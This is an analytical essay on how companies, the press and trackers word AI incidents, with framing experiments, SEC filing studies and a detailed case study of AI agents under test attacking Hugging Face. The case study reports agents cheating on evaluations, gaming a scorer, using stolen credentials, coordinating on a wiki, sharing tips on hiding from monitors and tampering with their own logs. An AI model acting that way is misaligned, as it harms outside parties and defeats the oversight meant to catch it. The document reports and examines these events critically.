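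*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, the 2025 experiment that found readers' experience with AI mattered, varied how the failure was described. It used an invented chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 students rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

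The average responsibility ratings barely differed between the two versions. The AI received 50 in the agentive version and 49 in the other, and the company received 72 and 69. The reported effects come from a statistical model that lets the influence of wording vary with readers' experience of AI. In that model, the agentive version raised the AI's responsibility among less experienced readers and lowered the company's overall. But the company's raw average was slightly higher in the agentive version, so a larger study is needed to test whether a company can reduce its blame by making its AI the subject of the sentence. Most of the students also had little experience of AI, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100, so claims about experienced readers rest on few people.

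The two texts differ in content as well as grammar. Only the agentive version calls the advice an error, and only that version describes Dr. A.I. as trying to give accurate advice. Even so, students in both groups held the company more responsible than the AI, and the AI more responsible than the patients.

A fuller presentation may influence people more than a few edited sentences do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers showed people short videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. Those who watched the companion video attributed more developed thoughts and emotions to the models than the other groups did. This result does not contradict Hou and colleagues, because a video about companionship changes the topic as well as the vocabulary. It suggests that a company's years of advertising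 could affect how people read its incident notice more than the verbs in the notice do.

### "Hallucination", "error" and "fabrication"

"Hallucination" is the best-known word for an AI failure. It usually means that a chatbot has confidently stated something false, such as by citing an article that does not exist. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception of something that is not there. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that this usage is misleading and potentially damaging, and uses the blunter word "bullshitting" in its title. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) discusses another medical metaphor, confabulation, which means filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive.

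An experiment on these labels would first have to define "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects dozens of definitions from published research. Some cover any unpredictable output, others any false information, and others only made-up facts and references. A company that reports a "hallucination" could therefore mean a wrong date or an invented court case. Replacing the word with "error" would keep the meaning in some cases, and "fabrication" would keep it in others. By the test for euphemism, "hallucination" is sometimes a gentler name for an invented source and sometimes just a vague name for a mistake.

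Nobody seems to have published an experiment that describes the same AI mistake to people using these different names and asks them how serious it is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a questionnaire for users, describes users' perceptions of such errors as largely unmeasured.

The closest experiment, *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), tested apologies. It showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot invented a citation, gave the wrong time for a reservation, or steered a woman toward nursing and teaching. Participants chose between pairs of apologies that just said sorry, explained how the mistake happened, or expressed sympathy. They generally preferred the explanation, but chose sympathy after the biased career advice. They considered the invented citation serious but had no clear preference among apologies for it. Because the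 experiment compared different mistakes rather than different names for the same mistake, it can't show whether the word "hallucination" makes a mistake seem less serious. It does suggest that people reading a notice want to know how the failure happened, at least when it doesn't demean anyone.

### Good reputations and bad errors

How a company describes its AI system before a failure can also affect how people react. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports that University at Buffalo researchers gave more than 300 working adults workplace scenarios in which they relied on an AI system. The researchers described the system to some participants as highly competent and to others in neutral terms. Participants then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. Praise raised trust in the system and made people more forgiving of minor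 errors. After a major error, trust fell sharply whichever description they had read. The article gives no effect sizes, so readers can't judge how much more forgiving the praise made people.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, did not praise the AI system and let people see its errors for themselves. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator looking for images harmful to children. Each watched the system classify 14 images. It made no mistakes for some participants and raised one false alarm for the rest. The false alarm was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand which false alarms were severe.

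Severe errors lowered trust, but only from 3.27 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. Among military operators, a severe final error lowered trust by about 0.9 points more than a mild one. The moderators' ratings showed no reliable differences. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the additional loss of trust from a late, severe error also shrank to a level that chance could explain.

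So the Buffalo result, in which a big error overwhelms everything else, probably depends on the setting. Participants in both experiments knew how bad the error was, because they either saw it or learned its size from a researcher with no reason to misstate it. A reader of an incident notice usually has to rely on the company for that information. If people forgive small errors by a system with a good reputation but not large ones, a company gains most from wording that makes a large failure seem small, and "limited impact" could do that more effectively than any gentler verb.

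Freel and colleagues' participants often wrote that they would trust such a system only if a person checked its decisions. But in the Fiat Chrysler experiment, people liked the brand less if it responded to an algorithm's error by promising human supervision. Perhaps people want supervision but take a promise of it as an admission that there was too little before.

### Messages meant to increase support for action

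The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that tests ways of talking about social issues, studied more broadly which descriptions of AI lead the public to see its harms as a matter for policy. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, group discussions and three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults. Survey participants read one of 32 short messages, or none, and then answered questions about AI.

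The published results, in a methods supplement, are small changes in belief relative to the people who read nothing:

- Explaining that people are involved at every stage of building and using AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by 4 percent in one version and 6 percent in another.
- Describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by less than 2 percent, but a version that added who holds power raised it by 6.5 percent.
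- Describing AI as amplifying society's biases reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4 percent.

None of these figures measures support for action. The surveys asked about policies, including a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm and a duty on companies to investigate and fix problems. But the charts FrameWorks Institute published cover only beliefs about bias and about how AI works, and only for messages it later recommended. With 32 messages and several outcomes, a few differences would look significant by chance. The evidence on support is qualitative. In interviews before and after reading about powerful groups controlling AI, people talked more afterwards about solutions such as industry regulation and open data. That round had 50 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the message would increase public support, or by how much.

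FrameWorks Institute also reports that discussing AI as a social justice issue, with real examples, makes it harder for people to dismiss harm as "glitches". This is again a finding about content, since the examples tell readers what happened to whom. The surveys are also old for a 2026 publication. They ended in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when many participants would have had little firsthand experience of AI mistakes.

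### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of a real AI incident notice. The Fiat Chrysler studies came closest, because their participants saw a real news item about a real recall. But the incident was a defect in a car's cruise control, the researchers supplied the cause, and the text of the tweet was the same for everyone. The Dr. A.I. experiment varied the account of an AI failure, but the failure was fictional and the narrator anonymous.

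The false tip to Philadelphia police would make a good test case, because the company and the police both published descriptions of it. One group could read that Claude had "submitted a sensitive form", another that it had "submitted a false tip", and another that a "rogue AI" had sent a "bogus tip". Half of each group would also see the text of the tip, to separate the effect of mild wording from the effect of missing facts. The "false tip" version would serve as a plain baseline, showing whether any difference came from softening or from exaggeration. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one for the name Charles would require about 200 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 400.

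Each text should name its author, since readers may discount a mild phrase from a company more than the same phrase from a reporter. A second experiment could vary only the certainty, comparing "may have submitted" with "submitted", and then send everyone a firm correction a week later. That would show whether a hedged first notice has a lasting effect when the hedge was honest. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with several incidents, because a result for one notice about one homicide website might not generalize.

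Participants would rate how serious the incident was and divide the blame among the model, the company and the staff who set up the test. They would also need to choose whether to give something up, such as part of their payment in exchange for using a rival's product in a later task. Researchers could recruit the insurers, regulators and police staff missing from the earlier studies, and ask them whether they would search their records that day, ask the company for logs or file the notice without acting on it.

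## The same incident in the words of companies and the press

Comparing how several parties described the same real incident, each for its own reasons, can show how much their wording differed and which words fit the facts, but not what effect each word had.

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face described the attack before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI then described it several times over five weeks, and outside reviewers checked part of its account.

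### Timeline

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its final report, and from a Fortune story, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

- 11 to 13 July: The attack on Hugging Face reached its height.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent system. It did not know which model was involved.
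- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.
- 28 and 29 July: OpenAI added updates to its post.
- 3 August: The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop this kind of test.
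- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page report and the summary. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had asked to review the incident, published a 91-page analysis.

### Nine descriptions compared

Hugging Face published its notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, and Axios reported on it four days later in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a post headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Within a day, Axios covered the post in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Fortune in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), and the German broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

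The table sorts these texts by the five choices in a disclosure. Nouns such as "breach" count as verbs here because they also name what happened.

| Text | Verb | Actor | Cause | Size | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | "intrusion", "unauthorized access" | an AI agent system, model unknown | weak points in its own data processing | "limited set" of datasets, several credentials, 17,000 recorded events | firm on the intrusion, open on customer data |
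| Axios headline, 20 July | "breach" | "AI agent" | none | none | attributed to Hugging Face |
| OpenAI headline, 21 July | "partner to address" | both companies | none | none | no hedge |
| OpenAI text, 21 July | "compromised", "cheat" | OpenAI's models | "hyperfocused" models with safeguards reduced for a test | "unprecedented" | "preliminary", but "all evidence suggests" on motive |
| Axios headline, 21 July | "breach caused by" | "one of its models" | none | none | attributed to OpenAI |
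| Kahn and Forlini headline, 21 July | "secretly broke out", "hacked" | "its AI models" | a wish to "cheat" on a test | none | attributed to OpenAI |
| Fatimah headline, 22 July | "went rogue", "hacked" | "its AI model" | the model's own conduct | none | attributed to OpenAI |
| OpenAI updates, 28 and 29 July | "exploited", "accessed" | the models | an unknown flaw in another firm's software | "a small number" of further cases | "based on our review to date" |
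| OpenAI summary, 26 August | "circumvented", "compromised" | OpenAI's models | "misaligned" actions, reduced safeguards, a weak response to early signs | "warning shot", no number of agents | firm on events, still reviewing its own response |

The widest gap in the table is between OpenAI's headline and the text beneath it, which were published together. The headline presents two companies cooperating, with no indication that one company's models had attacked the other. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Hugging Face Incident* sets it beside the BBC's headline, "OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack". But OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in the second paragraph of its post, and wrote further down that its models had used stolen credentials and looked for secret information they could use to cheat on a test. People who read only the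 headline would have a very different idea of what had happened from those who read the whole post.

Not all the press headlines are harsher than OpenAI's text. Axios' "breach caused by one of its models" is milder than much of the post, and it also makes the event seem smaller, because OpenAI had blamed a combination of models. DW's headline also refers to a single model. None of the headlines mentions how much damage the attack did. All of them attribute the claim to a company, which tells readers where the information came from, but DW's also attributes the word "rogue" to OpenAI, whose post does not use it. DW's story also quotes "tightly controlled digital testing ground" as the company's phrase, where the post has "highly isolated environment".

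### Softening, candour or advertising

OpenAI's post largely uses its mildest wording for the facts that were worst for the company, as we would expect if OpenAI was softening the news. OpenAI is blunt about the models, saying they went to "extreme lengths" and had "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It uses technical terms for its own decisions, such as running models with "reduced cyber refusals" and "without production classifiers", which means that it had left off filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous things.

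The attorneys general quoted a commentator who summarized the second phrase as "no guardrails". This wording is clearer but overstated, because OpenAI was also relying on an isolated test environment, although the isolation failed.

A more important case is the sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," which omits the date but is not a euphemism. By the dates in OpenAI's August summary, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's public notice and about a week after the attack peaked. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was asking as a possible victim. Readers of the July post could not have worked this out, and Kahn and Forlini reported that day that OpenAI had detected the attack and reached out to Hugging Face.

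There is also good evidence that OpenAI was candid. One day after it connected its models to the attack, it announced that they were responsible. Hugging Face had only suspected that a leading AI company was involved, but it had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out. Still, if OpenAI had mainly wanted to minimize the event, it could have admitted responsibility without calling the event unprecedented or using the word "cheat".

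By August OpenAI had become more critical of itself. Its summary includes the sentence "this incident should never have occurred". In the longer report published the same day, as Forlini quoted it, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, they "should have", which makes the lack of an earlier response a failure rather than a missed opportunity. The blunter wording is in the document that more people would read, the opposite of what happened with the July headline. It is also possible that two teams edited the texts and nobody compared them.

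The third possibility is that OpenAI was advertising. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at the software company Box, wrote that "both companies look great" in it. OpenAI came across as having made frighteningly capable models and dealt with them responsibly. The post partly supports these critics. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing early findings partly to help people judge "what models are now capable of", and it invited other defenders to apply for access to its cyber models.

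It is hard to tell a warning about a model's abilities from a boast about them, because both need the same words. Hugging Face used similar language on 16 July, when it did not know whose model it was describing. It called the attack "different from anything we had handled before" and wrote that it matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Hugging Face had its own reasons for using strong language, since losing to a new kind of attacker is less embarrassing than losing to an ordinary one, and the notice also showed off its use of AI in defence. But it had no OpenAI product to sell, so strong language about the attack is weak evidence that a company is advertising.

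The word "unprecedented" may also have helped OpenAI by suggesting that nobody could have prepared for the event. What the agents managed to do was new, but Kahn and Forlini reported that security experts had been warning about attacks by autonomous agents for the past year, and that OpenAI had published a post earlier that week about the same unreleased model escaping from its test environments.

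After OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", a spokesperson repeated the word to Fortune (2026) on 24 July, saying the event marked "an important moment for AI safety". The next day Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that the first cyber attack by an autonomous agent was "an unprecedented event" and deserved "an unprecedented response", including $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Four days earlier, in a statement for OpenAI's post, he had said he was "grateful for the collaboration" and had called the incident only "possibly the first of its kind".

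The attorneys general's list of records to preserve also quotes OpenAI's July post and its updates repeatedly, including the phrase about models that "identified and used publicly exposed credentials". A vaguer disclosure would have given them less to ask for, and companies may wrongly conclude that they should be less specific. But the list suggests that officials respond to specific facts in a text as well as to its tone. The attorneys general used harsh language themselves, writing that OpenAI "unleashed" a model and calling what followed "alarming misconduct", but their demands rest mostly on reported facts, such as the company's failure to notice the attack.

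That week, two US lawmakers proposed a bill under which any company that builds a top-tier AI system would need a working way to shut it down. Nobody can tell from the dates whether the wording of any announcement contributed to the bill, because the attack, Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's post and the headlines had all become public within a few days.

Softening explains the headline and the sentence about detection better than candour or advertising does. Candour explains the quick admission and the August summary. Advertising could explain all of these, but it is hard to establish from the words alone, and the attorneys general's demand that OpenAI stop such tests shows how much that kind of advertising would harm OpenAI.

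### "Went rogue" and "cheat"

Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifts blame. He took the companies to be saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." Going by OpenAI's July post and August summary, neither of which contains the phrase, it came from the press. His criticism fits OpenAI's sentence structure better than its word choice. The July post describes the models as identifying, exploiting, searching and inferring, and hardly mentions the people who set up the test.

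Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, made a broader version of this complaint. She objected to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilization and a conspiracy, arguing that such language distracts from OpenAI's human failures. According to Gizmodo, Patel replied to critics of his wording that he saw no value in "refusing to use the language of intention" for behaviour that makes no sense without it. Both can be right, because an account of the attack needs to explain what the agents were trying to do and can also name the people who turned off the safeguards.

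Several writers held the company responsible despite OpenAI's choice of grammatical subject. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* has "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face" in its subheading, which overstates the company's role if readers take it to mean the company planned the attack. TechCrunch blamed "OpenAI's human mistake" in its headline, as the commentary *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* noted. The attorneys general made OpenAI the subject of most of their accusations. Readers of the Dr. A.I. stories also blamed the company most.

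The word "rogue" conveys that no person ordered the attack, and OpenAI confirmed in August that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". But the word also suggests a machine that has turned against its makers. These agents were still trying to succeed at a test in which OpenAI had told them to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They went wrong by attacking a company outside the test, and some of them recognized this. The word describes some agents better than others, since one reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky but put its goal first, while others refused to take part.

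The word also prejudges the cause, because it implies only an alignment failure. OpenAI's August summary describes an operational failure as well. The agents cheated, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. OpenAI also had not applied its usual monitoring to the tests and had responded poorly to signs that staff noticed in late May. A plainer headline would be "OpenAI models under test attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack."

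"Cheat" has held up better than "rogue", though it seems a harsh word for a program. OpenAI used it, and it explains what the agents stood to gain. The problem was what people thought the cheating involved. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and introduced its explanation of their motive with "all evidence suggests". The attorneys general repeated that explanation as fact, writing that the agents wanted "to steal an answer key".

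METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that by then the agents already had a way to produce answers and were attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's summary still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, although it adds that many agents kept attacking after they had the answers they needed. Unlike "cheat", which fits both accounts, "steal the answers" fits only the earlier one. OpenAI had marked its findings as preliminary, but it was most confident about the agents' motive, the part that outside reviewers later corrected.

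The opposite happened with "secretly" in Fortune's headline. On 21 July, the published facts showed that OpenAI had failed to notice the agents, not that the agents were hiding. The August reviewers found that agents had tried to tamper with records of their own actions. The headline turned out to be partly right, but readers in July had no good reason to believe "secretly".

### From one or two agents to 700

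The reviewers also made the attack seem larger. According to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, they counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than people had believed, with 700 attackers "instead of one or two agents". OpenAI's report did not give the number, but the company told the newspaper it was accurate.

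Some of that growth came from a change of units. A model is a trained system, and an agent is one copy of it running on a task, so two models can run as hundreds of agents. In July, Kahn and Forlini wrote of two models, and Hugging Face had already recorded more than 17,000 actions by a "swarm". All these numbers can be true of the same attack. A reader who goes from "one of its models" to "700 agents" may think the attack was hundreds of times worse, although the reviewers' count did not change the harm to Hugging Face.

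Even so, the number of agents affects how serious the incident was. A single agent attacking an outside company could be a freak event. If hundreds joined in, the behaviour was common under those conditions and more likely to recur, and the company's monitoring missed much more. OpenAI's July phrase "a combination of OpenAI models" did not indicate how many agents were involved. The company was still investigating and may not have had a count by then. That excuse is weaker for the August report, which came out on the same day as the reviewers' figure.

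### A hijacked wiki and an unauthorized modification

The next disclosure dispute began on 4 September, when the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported that a "swarm of rogue OpenAI agents" had turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board. Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents, which traded tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI responded the next day with a statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that the agents "wrote to several internet sites".

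Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had said its agents "had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards". "Appropriated" was the reporter's paraphrase; it doesn't appear in OpenAI's statement and is stronger than what OpenAI wrote. It would be easy to misattribute to OpenAI because it sounds like a company's careful alternative to "hijacked".

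"Wrote to" could equally describe correcting a spelling mistake on a wiki. It leaves out the number of edits, the content of the messages and the backup pages that agents made when a moderator began deleting pages. "Hijacked" covers that behaviour better but suggests that the agents forced their way in, when anyone could edit the site. There was also evidence that agents had tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description. A fair sentence might be: "Our agents made thousands of edits to a public wiki to help one another cheat, and tried to keep their pages up when a moderator deleted them."

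The most important label was "misalignment". OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, for which its standard procedure included telling the public. It had treated misalignment, including the wiki incident, "largely as a research question" to be reported in research publications. By this account, whether people outside the company learned of the event depended on how OpenAI labelled it internally.

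The label may instead have justified a decision that officials had already made for other reasons. Reuters' sources said that officials learned of the wiki affair weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company did not say in its statement when it learned of the affair. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki but not when, so it remains unclear whether the decision came first.

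In an earlier case, the wording drew attention away from the model. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the instructions that tell the chatbot how to respond. The phrase is strong, because "unauthorized" accuses somebody of breaking the rules, but it does not identify anybody and makes the company sound like the victim. Readers needed to know who could alter the instructions of a public chatbot and why nobody had checked the change first. OpenAI's disclosures presented the model as the actor and xAI's presented an unnamed person, but both made it hard to tell who was responsible for oversight.

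### Percentages and counts

A company can also change how large a problem seems without changing any of its words. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million earlier that month. Multiplying the two gives:

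0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

"0.15 percent of users" and "1.2 million people" describe the same estimate, but the percentage makes the problem seem rare and the count makes it seem widespread. Readers need the percentage, or its equivalent of about one user in 670, to know how likely a given user is to be in this position. They need the count to decide how many crisis counsellors might be needed or whether the problem deserves a law.

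Neither number measures harm that ChatGPT caused, because people who were already considering suicide may have turned to it for help. A headline citing 1.2 million could therefore mislead people about the cause even though the arithmetic is right. The estimate also depends on how well OpenAI's methods detect the signs. To judge whether the rate is high, readers would need to know how common such signs are among similar people who don't use the product.

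The numbers in the Hugging Face disclosures have the same weakness. OpenAI's August summary reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with the protections of the public version of ChatGPT, but it doesn't give the rates before and after the drop. In a system that runs thousands of agents, a fall from 50 percent to 0.5 percent would leave a serious danger, while a fall from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent would leave a much smaller one.

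The same summary mentions that "some agents" walked away from the group. By the reviewers' figures, 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, or about 58 percent, joined the attack. The figures don't show how many of the other 500 or so refused and how many never got involved. "Some agents walked away", "700 agents attacked" and "58 percent joined in" are compatible, but a reader who saw only one of them would form a different view of how the models behave than a reader who saw only another.

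## What company filings and incident trackers record

Few AI incidents get as much scrutiny as the attack on Hugging Face. For most, the only written records that remain after the news coverage ends are what the company later tells its investors and the entry in an incident tracker.

Companies listed on US stock markets must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets. They file a 10-K every year, a 10-Q in most quarters and an 8-K when something important happens in between. Misleading statements in a filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so companies have less freedom there than in a blog post. But they are required to disclose only what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. They therefore don't have to report harm to other people unless it also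 matters to investors.

### Four incidents out of 307

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often an AI incident appears in the filings of the company involved. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. For each one, they looked up the organisations listed as the system's developer or deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) and traced subsidiaries to their parent companies. They excluded 243 incidents at private companies, 798 in which they could not confidently identify an organisation, and 41 at foreign or delisted companies. Of the remaining 307 incidents, at 21 companies, more than three-quarters involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft.

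The two researchers then searched filings from the following 12 months for the event, the technology and the type of harm, and read the matching passages in context. They sorted each incident into one of four tiers based on the strongest disclosure they found.

| Tier | What the company's filings contain | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | enough facts to identify the event | 4 |
| 2 | a resulting lawsuit, investigation or settlement, but not the event itself | 3 |
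| 3 | a general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| 4 | nothing related | 22 |

Only incidents in the first tier counted as identified. A filing did not have to use the words "artificial intelligence" as long as its facts pointed to the event in the database, so a company could not fail the test just by choosing a mild word. The other 303 cases are therefore omissions rather than euphemisms, although a company can have a good reason to omit an event that hardly affects its finances.

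Money and lawsuits seem to matter most. Zillow, the property company, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that bought homes on an algorithm's advice. General Motors had two of the four identified incidents, one of them with a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors, or the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content, reached even the second tier.

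It is less clear whether companies are more likely to disclose worse incidents. They disclosed the event or its legal consequences for 2 of 42 severe incidents, 1 of 50 moderate ones and 4 of 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, the researchers could expect to detect a difference only if companies had disclosed about 13 percent of severe incidents, roughly seven times the rate for limited ones.

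The overall result is better supported. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents, without relying on search terms, and found no missed disclosures. Leaving out the five companies with the most incidents raised the share with any disclosure in the first two tiers from 2.3 to 7.5 percent, but three of the four remaining disclosures came from General Motors.

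The study did not cover press releases, investor calls or company websites, where a company may have described the incident at length. The database also depends on press coverage, so it lacks failures that no reporter heard about. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident's absence from the filings does not show that the company broke the law.

### Warnings about what could happen

Companies write about AI risk in general much more than they used to. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. They also read the risk statements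 of 50 companies closely and found that legal and competitive risks came up most often and that many statements were generic.

Chincholikar and Chawla found no corresponding rise in disclosures of actual incidents. Of the 278 general warnings in their third tier, only 84 matched both the technology and the harm involved. For example, a company whose chatbot had given a child dangerous advice would be placed in that tier if it had warned investors only that chatbots might infringe copyright.

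Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies had warned of the relevant type of risk in their filings both before and after AI incidents. They sorted 1,901 incidents from three trackers, along with the companies' warnings, into 24 types of risk. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings warned of the relevant type of risk both before and after the chatbot incident, but never did so for the search incident.

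Overall, companies had warned of the relevant type of risk before 45 percent of incidents. For half of the incidents, they disclosed it neither before nor after. They covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that can cost them money. People can sue a company that violates their privacy, but disinformation rarely gives any one person a claim. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers saw only the filings, not what each incident cost.

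Companies seldom added anything about a risk to their warnings after an incident. Of the 845 incidents for which companies had covered the risk both before and after, 378 were followed by no change to the relevant passage and another 368 by edits that added nothing about the risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent, close to the 1.3 percent that Chincholikar and Chawla found using a different method.

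A warning such as "our AI agents could make errors" remains true after the agents have made errors, but many investors will take it to mean that no errors have happened yet. Allmendinger and colleagues note that presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors. They give the example of Meta, which added AI agents to its listed risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

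Warnings also become less informative as more companies copy them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research that found warnings were associated with later breaches until 2011, when SEC guidance led companies to include them whatever their exposure. AI risk language has spread from 4 to 43 percent of companies and may be becoming less informative in the same way, so an investor can't infer much about a company's incidents from its mention of AI risk.

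### How four trackers label an event

Trackers can include private companies, which the filings studies leave out. Allmendinger and colleagues linked one such company, OpenAI, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. But trackers differ in who writes the labels and what the labels mean.

The AI Incident Database relies on news reports that people submit. Human editors group reports of the same event under one number and often hedge the title, as in "Urban VPN Proxy Browser Extension Reportedly Harvested and Sold Private AI Chatbot Conversations". The database's fields for the people and organisations involved also include the word "alleged". This cautious wording protects both the editors and people who have not had a chance to answer an accusation.

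Hedged wording can stay in an incident record after the doubt has been resolved. The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, has an entry about a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who "Reportedly Used" a licence-plate reader system to track a woman. Next to it is the headline of a report that he "Pleads Guilty" to illegally searching confidential police databases. That headline does not name the licence-plate system, so the editors may have had a reason to keep "reportedly". Still, if editors use the same adverb for an accusation and for an incident that somebody has admitted, readers cannot use it to judge the strength of the evidence.

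The fields can also mix very different kinds of responsibility. Allmendinger and colleagues found an incident in which hackers exploited an AI system run by Meta, and the database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers.

The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically and uses software to label each event as an incident or a hazard. The software labeled one event an "AI Hazard" because, according to an explanation the OECD marks as AI-generated, "the article does not describe an actual incident of harm". Since the label is based on the article, an event with real victims could also be labeled a hazard if the reporter did not know about them.

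The monitor also does not hedge as the database's editors do. One title from 2 December reads "Icecat Sues OpenAI Over Unauthorized Use of Product Database in ChatGPT Training". The title presents it as settled that the use was unauthorized, though that is presumably what the lawsuit is about. The OECD does warn readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. People also curate this list, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Because its name includes controversies, an objection to a system might be enough to put that system on the list.

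These differences affect which events appear in the data. After Allmendinger and colleagues removed duplicates and dropped the OECD items that involved no harm, they had 9,001 incidents. Of these, 6,129 (68 percent) came only from the OECD's monitor. The OECD's larger count partly reflects missed duplicates or looser grouping of news, and partly the volume of articles that software can process.

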